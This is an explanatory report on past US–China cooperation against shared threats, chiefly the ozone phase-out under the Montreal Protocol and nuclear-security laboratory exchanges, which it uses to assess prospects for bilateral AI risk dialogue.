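# US–China cooperation on shared transnational threats and what it suggests for AI

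## What counts as a shared threat and as lasting cooperation

Since establishing full diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States and China have worked together, on and off, against dangers that cross borders, including ozone depletion, the theft of nuclear material, climate change, epidemics, terrorism, financial collapse and trafficking in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a working group on the risks of artificial intelligence, according to *U.S.-China Relations*, a timeline by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. People who want the two governments to go further on AI now cite the older cases as precedents.

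### Relations since 1979

The opening grew out of a common threat, though of an older kind. China fell out with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when Moscow was also Washington's chief adversary. The split led Americans to reconsider the benefits of better relations with China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), another American think tank. President Richard Nixon visited in 1972, and the two countries normalised relations on January 1, 1979. That April, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires Washington to provide Taiwan with defensive arms, and the dispute over the island has since interrupted joint work.

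Relations between the United States and China were uneven during the years of engagement. The United States froze them after the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, but from 1993 President Bill Clinton pursued what he called "constructive engagement". In 2000 he signed the law that gave China permanent normal trade relations and cleared the way for it to join the World Trade Organization. Trade between the two countries grew from $5 billion in 1980 to $231 billion in 2004. But NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001.

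The rivalry intensified under President Donald Trump, who first took office in 2017. He announced sweeping tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018, and in 2020 officials in each country blamed the other country for the COVID-19 pandemic. The Biden administration kept the tariffs and in October 2022 restricted exports of advanced computing chips. By April 11, 2025, early in Trump's second term, American tariffs on Chinese goods were 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods were 125 percent.

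Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and adopted a one-year trade truce, part of what Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes as a period of "relative strategic calm". China's commitments, as listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), included halting the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, which made a public-health matter part of a trade bargain. On November 9, 2026, China extended its side of the truce by two months. It will keep suspending a 24 percent additional tariff until January 10, 2027, while a 10 percent one stays in force, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026).

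### The argument from precedent

Reduced to its bones, the argument for cooperation on AI is this:

1. Both governments say that they fear AI which people cannot control.
2. Both governments have cooperated before on dangers that they said they had in common.
3. Therefore they can cooperate on AI.

Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain dialogues on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a standing forum between the two armed forces. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a Chinese version of the argument, starting from the worry that AI could put dangerous biology within reach of small groups. It argues that because neither country would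 benefit from this, the two should keep talking about AI safety even while they compete.

Checking the claim about fear requires a definition of threat recognition. Here, it means that both governments officially state that a danger harms them, whatever priority each gives it. This bar has to be low because if recognition included a willingness to act, it would lead to action by definition, and we could not use the precedents to test whether it does.

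The two governments meet even this low standard unevenly on AI. At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again called for cooperation on safety. A government can reject a rule and still recognize the danger, and the White House had agreed in September to a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That phrase officially recognizes some risk, but it does not specify whether the risks include loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an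 AI system.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the two governments "can" cooperate in the sense that joint action is possible. One precedent is enough to show that, and hardly anyone would dispute it. To show that the two governments are likely to act together and keep doing so, the argument needs the further premise, which its supporters seldom state, that governments that recognise the same danger each have sufficient reason to do their part in reducing it.

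This is false as a general claim. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) explained why with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player pursues its own interest and both get a result that neither wants. Many international problems resemble it, and no world government exists to impose the better outcome. The record of great powers gives a second reason for doubt. *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* (Jones, 2021) observes that they all oppose terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons in the abstract, but what they do in a particular case depends on their territorial and security interests there.

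### How threats differ in structure

The gap between recognising a threat and acting on it depends a good deal on the kind of threat. Protection against a danger that crosses borders is often a global public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a country from the benefit and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on catastrophic biological risks, applies both conditions to the prevention of engineered pandemics and finds that they mostly hold. Exceptions include stockpiled antibiotics, which run out.

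*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort counts. Some depend on the combined efforts of all states, some on the states that contribute the least, and some on a single best effort. Suppose two countries each decide whether to spend $3 billion on reducing a danger. If both spend, each receives protection worth $4 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. If neither spends, each gains nothing. Both governments therefore recognise the threat and would rather act together than not at all. The cases differ only in what happens when one country acts alone.

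| One country's net gain if... | both act | it acts alone | only the other acts | neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort counts (emissions) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| The weakest member decides (outbreaks, nuclear theft) | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| One effort suffices (diverting an asteroid) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In a simple example, a country spends 3 to cut its emissions, and its cut spares each country damage worth 2. If both countries cut, each gains 1. If only one cuts, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither cuts, both get 0. Each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both end with 0 when they could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and greater recognition of the threat does not solve it, but changing the payoffs can. One such change is a domestic co-benefit, meaning a gain that a country gets at home whatever others do. If cutting emissions also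 brought cleaner city air worth more than 1, each country would cut without waiting for the other.

Outbreaks work differently. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic article on COVID-19, points out that if one country relaxes its controls and provokes an outbreak, every other country suffers. Nuclear theft is similar, since a thief needs only one badly guarded store. In the extreme case, a country that acts alone loses 3 and gains nothing. But if it is confident that the other will act, it does better by acting too (1 instead of 0). Both outcomes are stable, whether both countries act or neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each government believes the other will do, so reliable information may be enough to bring about cooperation.

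*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a review of the economics of eradication, describes a harder case, in which the last country with a disease has no reason of its own to eliminate it, even after every other country has. Suppose there are ten countries, and elimination costs the last one 5 but brings it a benefit of only 4, leaving it short by 1. The other nine would each gain 4 from eradication. If each contributed 0.2, they would raise 1.8, enough to cover the shortfall. Such a payment, in money, technology or some other concession, is called a side payment.

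The problem is milder when one country's effort is enough to protect both. A country that diverts an asteroid at its own expense gains 1, which is better than being hit, and the other country gains 4. One of them will probably act, so the dispute is over who pays. But if the cost rose from 3 to 5, neither country would act alone, even though diverting the asteroid would be worth 8 to the two together, and they would have to share the cost.

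Real threats are seldom so pure. Arce and Sandler (2001) argued in *Transnational public goods* that intermediate types are common in cross-border problems: "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still add something, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest contribution matters most. The example also gives both countries the same stake, which is often wrong. In an asymmetric threat, both sides acknowledge the danger, but it hurts one far more than the other. A government that expects to save 0.5 by spending 3 can be sincerely concerned and still decline to spend.

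### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" is as loose a word as "threat". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favours cooperation in the sense of a modest exchange of technical best practices, and advises against anything resembling an arms-control deal. Someone else who favours cooperation might mean such a deal, so it helps to distinguish four levels of cooperation.

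The lowest level of cooperation is the joint statement. At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, for example, the two governments declared that they would boost their cooperation over the next decade. A joint statement can make further cooperation easier, but neither side gives up much by signing it.

The next kind of cooperation is exchanging information, such as intelligence, scientific data or warnings. Jones cites the example of American and Russian officials sharing intelligence to help shut down the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Each side gives the other useful information and may reveal how it obtained it.

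In joint operations, the two sides commit people and equipment to a common task. For example, Chinese and Russian warships have coordinated with NATO's against Somali pirates. Operations can be narrow, and two governments may run one well even if they agree on little else.

The highest level consists of commitments that the other side can verify by means the promising state does not control. The "phase one" trade deal of January 2020 is an example, although it did not concern a transnational threat. China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods over two years, and American officials could compare that promise with their own export figures. A promise to report outbreaks promptly is much harder to check, because the government that makes it also runs the hospitals and laboratories where the first cases appear.

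The order reflects how much each government limits its own freedom to act, and two governments need not go through the levels in sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to verifiable limits on nuclear weapons while running few joint operations of any kind.

### Three tests of durability

High-level cooperation does not always last. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, to which the United States and China were both parties, is at the top of the scale because it included inspections, but Trump withdrew the United States from it after he succeeded Barack Obama. Cooperation is durable if the joint work continues after a change of government, a bilateral crisis or the discovery of a breach. An arrangement may survive one of these and not another, so each needs a separate assessment.

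The test of a change of government applies mainly to the United States. The White House has passed from one party to the other six times since 1992, while the Communist Party has governed China throughout. The nearest Chinese equivalent in recent decades is the turnover of November 2012, when Xi replaced Hu Jintao as party leader and about 70 percent of the members of the major leadership bodies changed. Cooperation that began and ended under a single American president has not faced this test.

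The United States and China have had enough crises to test whether their cooperation lasts. When an American court indicted five Chinese hackers in May 2014, Beijing suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended talks on climate change, which had no connection with her visit. Making cooperation on one matter depend on another is called issue linkage. Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the climate talks that November. Such an interruption is a partial failure, and its seriousness depends on the threat. Three months without climate talks probably make little difference to global temperatures, but three months of silence during an outbreak could defeat the purpose of an agreement to share information.

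A discovered breach is the hardest of the three tests to find evidence on, because someone has to be able to discover the breach. Joint statements are often too vague to break. When a promise is definite but no outsider can check it, the absence of known breaches may mean that both sides kept their word or that nobody could look. The test therefore applies properly only to arrangements in which a breach came to light. An arrangement passes if the parties then used it to obtain an explanation or a correction, and kept the arrangement going.

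## The ozone phase-out

The agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals has faced all three tests of durability, including the discovery of a breach in China. It has also worked. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an environmental policy institute. It is less clear how much of this Washington and Beijing achieved by working together.

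### What the 1987 treaty required

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. They are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, turning it into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

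Two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, described the danger in 1974, but governments agreed on cuts only after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years, and then had ten more to cut it by half. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

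### Why the United States wanted a treaty

In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and began asking other countries to do the same in 1983. The agreement it first sought would therefore have cost it almost nothing.

The proposed 50 percent cut split Ronald Reagan's cabinet. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and opposed the deeper cut, while Secretary of State George Shultz and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended it. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30 percent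 cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18 that he did not have the answers, but by June 24 he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him, though Shultz's lobbying may have mattered as much as the council's estimates.

The EPA's own estimate, which Sunstein reproduces, compared three scenarios: no controls, the United States alone making the treaty's cuts, and the treaty taking effect.

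| | No controls | US acts alone | Treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by acting alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The estimate is questionable because it counts cancers as far ahead as 2165 and assigns a dollar value to each death. Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have brought the country $137 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion.

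The last row of the table shows why Washington wanted a treaty anyway. By 2100, American cuts alone would have saved almost none of the ozone layer, because other countries' growing output would have offset them. Their participation was worth a further $2,202 billion to the United States, and China was the largest producer and consumer of the chemicals in the developing world.

American industry also changed its position. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had told a Senate panel that the theory was speculative, but in 1986 it publicly supported an international freeze. Sunstein finds the reasons unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American firms were making progress with substitutes. They could expect to sell more of the substitutes if other countries also had to give up CFCs. DuPont warned that a narrow agreement would drive production to countries that had not signed.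 European officials suspected that the American producers had developed their substitutes in secret.

### China's price for joining

Chinese scientists had been studying ozone depletion since 1984. In September 1989 China joined the Vienna Convention, a 1985 agreement that committed its members to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. China had recognised the threat by then at the latest, but it stayed out of the Montreal Protocol for almost two more years.

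*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) reconstructs the dispute in Beijing from interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its CFC plants, most of them newly built, if China had to import substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and the technology, and that the treaty would slow its growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, favored joining because the trade ban would otherwise keep them from exporting refrigerators made with CFCs to member countries.

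The ministries decided that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help for developing countries. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki in 1989 and lobbied for it with India. They argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs and should bear most of the cost of the remedy. China and India also had strong bargaining power, because they could have increased their own output enough to offset much of the industrial countries' cuts.

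The London Amendment of 1990 set up the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis, to pay developing countries' costs of giving up the chemicals, as they had wanted. The parties also agreed to stricter limits than the original Protocol's, ending the use of CFCs altogether by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. China acceded to the Protocol and the London Amendment on June 14, 1991, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

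This sequence comes close to an experiment because only the money was new in 1991. China had recognised the threat in 1989, and the trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987. The comparison is imperfect because the ban hurt outsiders more as more countries joined. Zhao and Ortolano also mention China's wish to appear a responsible power, but they treat the Fund as the dominant incentive, and the ministries' condition supports them. Sunstein adds that most developing countries did not expect the domestic benefits of the cuts to cover their costs. Ozone loss threatened countries unequally, partly because the skin cancers that alarmed Americans mainly affect people with light skin.

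### How the Multilateral Fund works

Industrial countries pay into the Fund and negotiate its budget every three years. A committee of seven industrial and seven developing countries approves the grants, and the World Bank and three UN agencies help carry out the projects. A country that wants money must first draw up a national programme, with an office to run it, and then report each year on its production and use of the chemicals.

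The Fund pays only the "incremental cost", which is how much more a country spends to produce the same goods without a chemical than with it. If a company needs a new refrigerator production line, and a line that uses CFCs costs $10 million while one that avoids them costs $13 million, the Fund pays the $3 million difference. The company is then no worse off than if the treaty did not exist. In principle, this side payment is just large enough to remove the reason to refuse. In practice, the recipient knows its costs better than the donors do, and Zhao and Ortolano report that Chinese ministries had an incentive to overstate their industries' use of the chemicals to qualify for more money.

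At first the Fund approved its grants project by project, and each factory had to apply. This went badly in China. The environment agency's new ozone office had no experience managing such projects, which usually ran late. More than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing, and many had never heard of the Fund or of the need to cut CFCs. In 1996 China exceeded its own targets for ozone-depleting chemicals by 94 percent in production and 65 percent in consumption.

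From 1998, China moved to grants for whole sectors, beginning with halons. The committee approved one plan for the industry, promised the full incremental cost and released the money each year only if China met that year's target. The government then issued tradable production quotas that shrank each year. It also held auctions in which companies bid to shut down production lines for a price per kilogram of ozone-depleting capacity. The agency paid the lowest bids first until that year's money ran out, so companies had a reason to bid close to their real costs.

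The sector plan also put a ceiling on the whole industry. When grants covered single factories, another factory could expand and cancel the gain. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, concluded that sector funding was far more effective because it closed major loopholes. By 1999 China's production and use of halons were both about 44 percent below their 1995–97 average, and it had met the deadline for freezing CFCs.

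Two things weaken the comparison a little. In 1997, a year before the first sector plan, Beijing had put local environmental bureaus in charge of inspecting factories and collecting data, which must account for some of the improvement. The treaty also used average output in 1995–97 as the baseline for the freeze, when China was overshooting its own targets, so the freeze was fairly easy to meet.

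The grants grew as the treaty covered more chemicals. In 2011 the Fund granted China $265 million to reduce its use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging substitutes for CFCs, according to the IIR's *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*. In April 2013 it offered up to $385 million more to end HCFC production by 2030, as UN News reported in *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), a press release from the same week, gives the figure as $380 million. China made 92 percent of the developing world's HCFCs, so no grant to another developing country could have cut production as much. China was to receive $95 million over the first four years, and the Fund would verify its progress before paying any more.

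By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved a total of $1.58 billion for China, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is about $46 million for each year of membership. The total was very small compared with the $2,202 billion that the EPA estimated other countries' participation was worth to the United States alone.

### The CFC-11 breach

China reported that it had phased out CFCs by 2010, as the treaty required. In May 2018, a paper in *Nature* by American and European scientists showed that the amount of CFC-11, one of these chemicals, in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2013 as in the decade before. Someone was emitting an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The paper's evidence suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

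In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese makers of insulating foam were using CFC-11. It had gone undercover to buy and test chemicals from Chinese suppliers. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) summarises the group's explanation. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out an HCFC that foam makers relied on. The price of HCFCs rose, and some companies secretly went back to CFC-11. If this is right, the phase-out of HCFCs helped cause the breach of the earlier phase-out of CFCs.

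The group accused 18 companies and estimated that China had emitted an average of about 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2017, within the range that the *Nature* paper had suggested. Air measurements offered an independent way to check where the gas was coming from. For decades scientists put their monitoring stations in remote places to sample well-mixed background air. Those stations can show that global emissions have risen, but not where. Newer stations, including those at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, near Taiwan, are closer to industry. Their readings stay near the background level until the wind brings air from an industrial region, and then they spike. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* explains that the CFC-11 spikes at Gosan grew larger after 2012.

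To locate the source, researchers use weather records to simulate the path of the air in the days before it reached the station. A single spike narrows the search only to the broad strip of land the air crossed, but the wind keeps changing, so years of readings give many overlapping strips. If the spikes appear when the air has passed over Shandong and not when it has passed over Japan, Shandong is the more likely source. Researchers then use a computer to find the map of emissions that best reproduces the whole series of readings, including the height of each spike.

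Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, did this for Gosan and Hateruma. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They also considered whether the gas was leaking from foam made before the ban, but there was far too little old foam to account for the increase. They could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise, because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

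China first responded by attacking its accusers. Yang attended the treaty meeting of July 2018, where the Chinese delegation praised the *Nature* paper but condemned the campaign group's report as "baseless accusations" drawn from unreliable sources. The European Union had the issue put on the agenda, and Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFCs.

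China began a crackdown within weeks. Between August and October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies, detected CFC-11 in the products of ten, and found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. In November, China's delegation admitted that the country's monitoring system was "extremely weak". Inspectors used portable detectors in a second nationwide campaign in the summer of 2019, and the government introduced rewards for informants. In 2024 it raised the penalties substantially.

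Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year emitted in 2008–2012, according to a 2021 analysis of readings from Gosan and Hateruma. The breach therefore does not seem to have substantially delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, although up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products in the region and will leak out over time.

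It is harder to judge how much the crackdown contributed to the fall in emissions. The 29.9 tonnes that inspectors found in 2018 equal less than half a percent of one year's excess emissions, so either the inspectors missed most of the producers or most had already stopped. There is some evidence that they had stopped. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFC-11, dropped one to two years before emissions of CFC-11, which suggests that production was declining during 2017 and 2018. Part of that decline may have happened before officials in Beijing came under any pressure.

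Even so, the arrangement held up after a breach was discovered. The parties used the treaty to demand an explanation, China corrected the problem and reported on it, and the Fund kept paying. The lack of a formal finding against China probably made the correction easier but may also have weakened the deterrent.

The independent verification, however, was largely a matter of luck. The stations and the campaign group were independent of the treaty as well as of China, and the treaty's own system of national reports had missed the production for about five years. In 2024 the parties set aside $400,000 to assess sites for more stations. They are now arguing over HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, because measured emissions exceed what countries report. The United States drafted a decision on this in October 2024, China responded with its own draft, and the parties agreed on a common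 text. A year later, gaps between measured and reported emissions were still among the more contentious items at the parties' annual meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

### From HFCs to the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs, do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Every year from 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed bringing them under the Montreal Protocol, and China, India and Brazil objected. Chinese delegates argued that HFCs were a climate issue and belonged in the UN climate talks.

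Dialogue Earth's *China's shifting stance on hydrofluorocarbons* traces the resistance to the country's chemical companies. They had invested heavily in HFCs under the earlier phase-outs, and the investment was starting to pay off. At the state-owned producer Sinochem Lantian, profits on the main HFC for car air conditioners and on other substitutes rose 48 percent between 2010 and 2011. The environment ministry, which led China's delegation, was too weak to overrule the industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body then in charge of climate policy, was strong enough but had little say in the ozone talks.

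At their Sunnylands summit in June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to use the Montreal Protocol's institutions to reduce HFCs while also keeping the gases within the UN climate treaty, which gave the planning commission a role. American pressure was only part of why China agreed. The United States, Japan and Europe were all discussing limits of their own, so Chinese makers of air conditioners faced different rules across their export markets and stood to gain from a single set. The planning commission had also begun to warn the chemical companies that tighter limits were coming.

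In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which sets schedules for cutting HFCs and should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. China accepted it on June 17, 2021, eight years after Sunnylands and with a different American president in office. The United States has also ratified it. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

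The Fund's finances are now under more strain than the treaty's rules. In 2023 donors agreed to put almost $1 billion into the Fund over three years, its largest replenishment. For 2027–2029 the treaty's technical panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported. But in November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The second Trump administration has stayed in the talks and pressed for a smaller replenishment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that US delegates called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", while China wanted the replenishment to match the needs the panel had identified. The US complaint had some basis, since New Zealand also objected that earlier overestimates had left a large unspent balance. The United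 States has gone further in the past and proposed to reclassify China as a developed country, which would bring China's deadlines forward and end its access to the Fund.

### How much of it was bilateral

Very little of this was direct cooperation between the United States and China. In 1987 the Americans' main opponent was the European Community, and China had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol. China then bargained alongside India against the industrial countries, including the United States. American money reached Chinese factories through a common fund with other donors. Stations in South Korea and Japan provided the evidence of the CFC-11 breach, and the European Union put the matter on the agenda. The one clearly bilateral step was the 2013 understanding, which became binding limits only after all the parties adopted an amendment.

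The treaty nevertheless needed both countries. It would have been weaker without American pressure in 1987, and it could not have worked without China, which by 1997 produced about a third of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals.

The multilateral setting also helps explain why the work survived. China joined in 1991, when relations with Washington were still strained by the Tiananmen massacre, and the breach surfaced only weeks after Trump announced his tariffs in 2018. Neither government could have stopped the phase-out at either time by cancelling a meeting with the other, and leaving the treaty would have meant a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals with nearly every other country. Two governments managing a danger by themselves would face no such penalty for leaving, and would have to provide their own funding and monitoring.

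## Nuclear security from laboratory exchanges to the summits of 2010–2016

American and Chinese officials came closer to managing a danger by themselves when they worked to keep nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. Much of this work was bilateral, and neither government faced a trade ban if it stopped. Cooperation between weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999 and has not recovered, but civilian institutes kept working together long enough to remove weapons-grade uranium from Nigeria during a trade war.

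### Why security was easier than arms control

Nuclear security protects weapons, and the materials for making them, from theft and sabotage, whereas arms control limits the weapons that states hold. A government that guards its uranium better gives up no military power, and it is among the first to benefit because anyone who steals the material is already inside the country. It can also take advice on physical security without revealing how many warheads it has.

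Arms control requires more than nuclear security cooperation does, especially from the weaker side. In early 2026 the United States had about 5,200 warheads, Russia 5,450 and China perhaps 600, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a memoir by the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. China has refused three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and inspections could help a stronger rival target China's weapons.

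A permissive action link is an electronic lock that stops a warhead from exploding unless somebody enters the right code. It guards against thieves, but it is also part of a weapon. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with such locks, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Their reading was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, qualifies as an existing one under the treaty.

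A better reason for caution was that a lock has to fit the weapon, so engineers who help install one may learn how the other side's warhead works and reveal features of their own. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Jeffrey Ding has drawn lessons for AI safety from this problem.

The danger remained after the refusal. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads were probably not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. China relied on strict handling rules instead. Hecker and his colleagues also thought Russia might by then have helped China with the locks.

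### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

The exchange grew out of personal contacts. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had close but little-known ties to the weapons programme. He had arranged Agnew's visit, and in 1990 he invited five more Americans to Lop Nur. Three of them had links to American intelligence, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. What American visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. In return, the Americans offered their knowledge of how to guard and account for nuclear material.

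The Soviet collapse in 1991 made that knowledge seem more urgent because it left Russia struggling to protect its nuclear stocks. Hecker went to China in March 1994 partly to see whether its nuclear complex was equally vulnerable. He found no comparable turmoil, but safety and security practices were lax or non-existent at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body in Beijing.

That July the State Department approved regular exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is an account of the programme by a project manager at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories. Officials from six American agencies supervised the programme. Each side paid for its own contributions, and no money went to China.

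China's weapons scientists had proposed joint work on lasers, shock waves and computational physics as well as on safeguarding nuclear materials, but the State Department at first allowed only non-proliferation and safeguards. Hu Side, who headed the Chinese weapons academy in the 1990s, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related tasks. Many of his colleagues probably accepted security work to gain access to American science.

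The main project was a demonstration of nuclear material protection, control and accounting at the civilian institute in June 1998. Physical protection keeps intruders out of a store. Control limits who may go in and what they may handle. Accounting compares the material in the store with the records, and it is the main defence against an employee who steals a little at a time. If the records list 50 kilograms but the measured amount is 49.5, and the gap is too large to be a measuring error, somebody has to explain it. The Chinese provided the vault, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments. The Americans provided sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and the accounting software.

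China refused joint work closely related to its nuclear arsenal. In 1996 the Americans proposed that the two countries jointly analyse tremors from mining, so that monitors of the nuclear test ban would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear explosion. China's weapons academy replied that this was outside its scope. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests also declined, because it feared that outsiders might use the data to work out the power of past explosions.

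### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October it extended the inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. On May 25, 1999, the committee reported that China had stolen secrets about the W-88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

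The committee also suggested that weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls. Defenders of the programme replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah assessed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence. It found that China had obtained classified design information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work, but thought it more likely that China had used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel recommended weighing the value of contacts between the laboratories before giving them up.

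Hecker has an obvious interest in defending Los Alamos, and he stresses that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. The panel found that China had obtained secrets, but this is compatible with his point, since no one has shown that China got them through the exchange.

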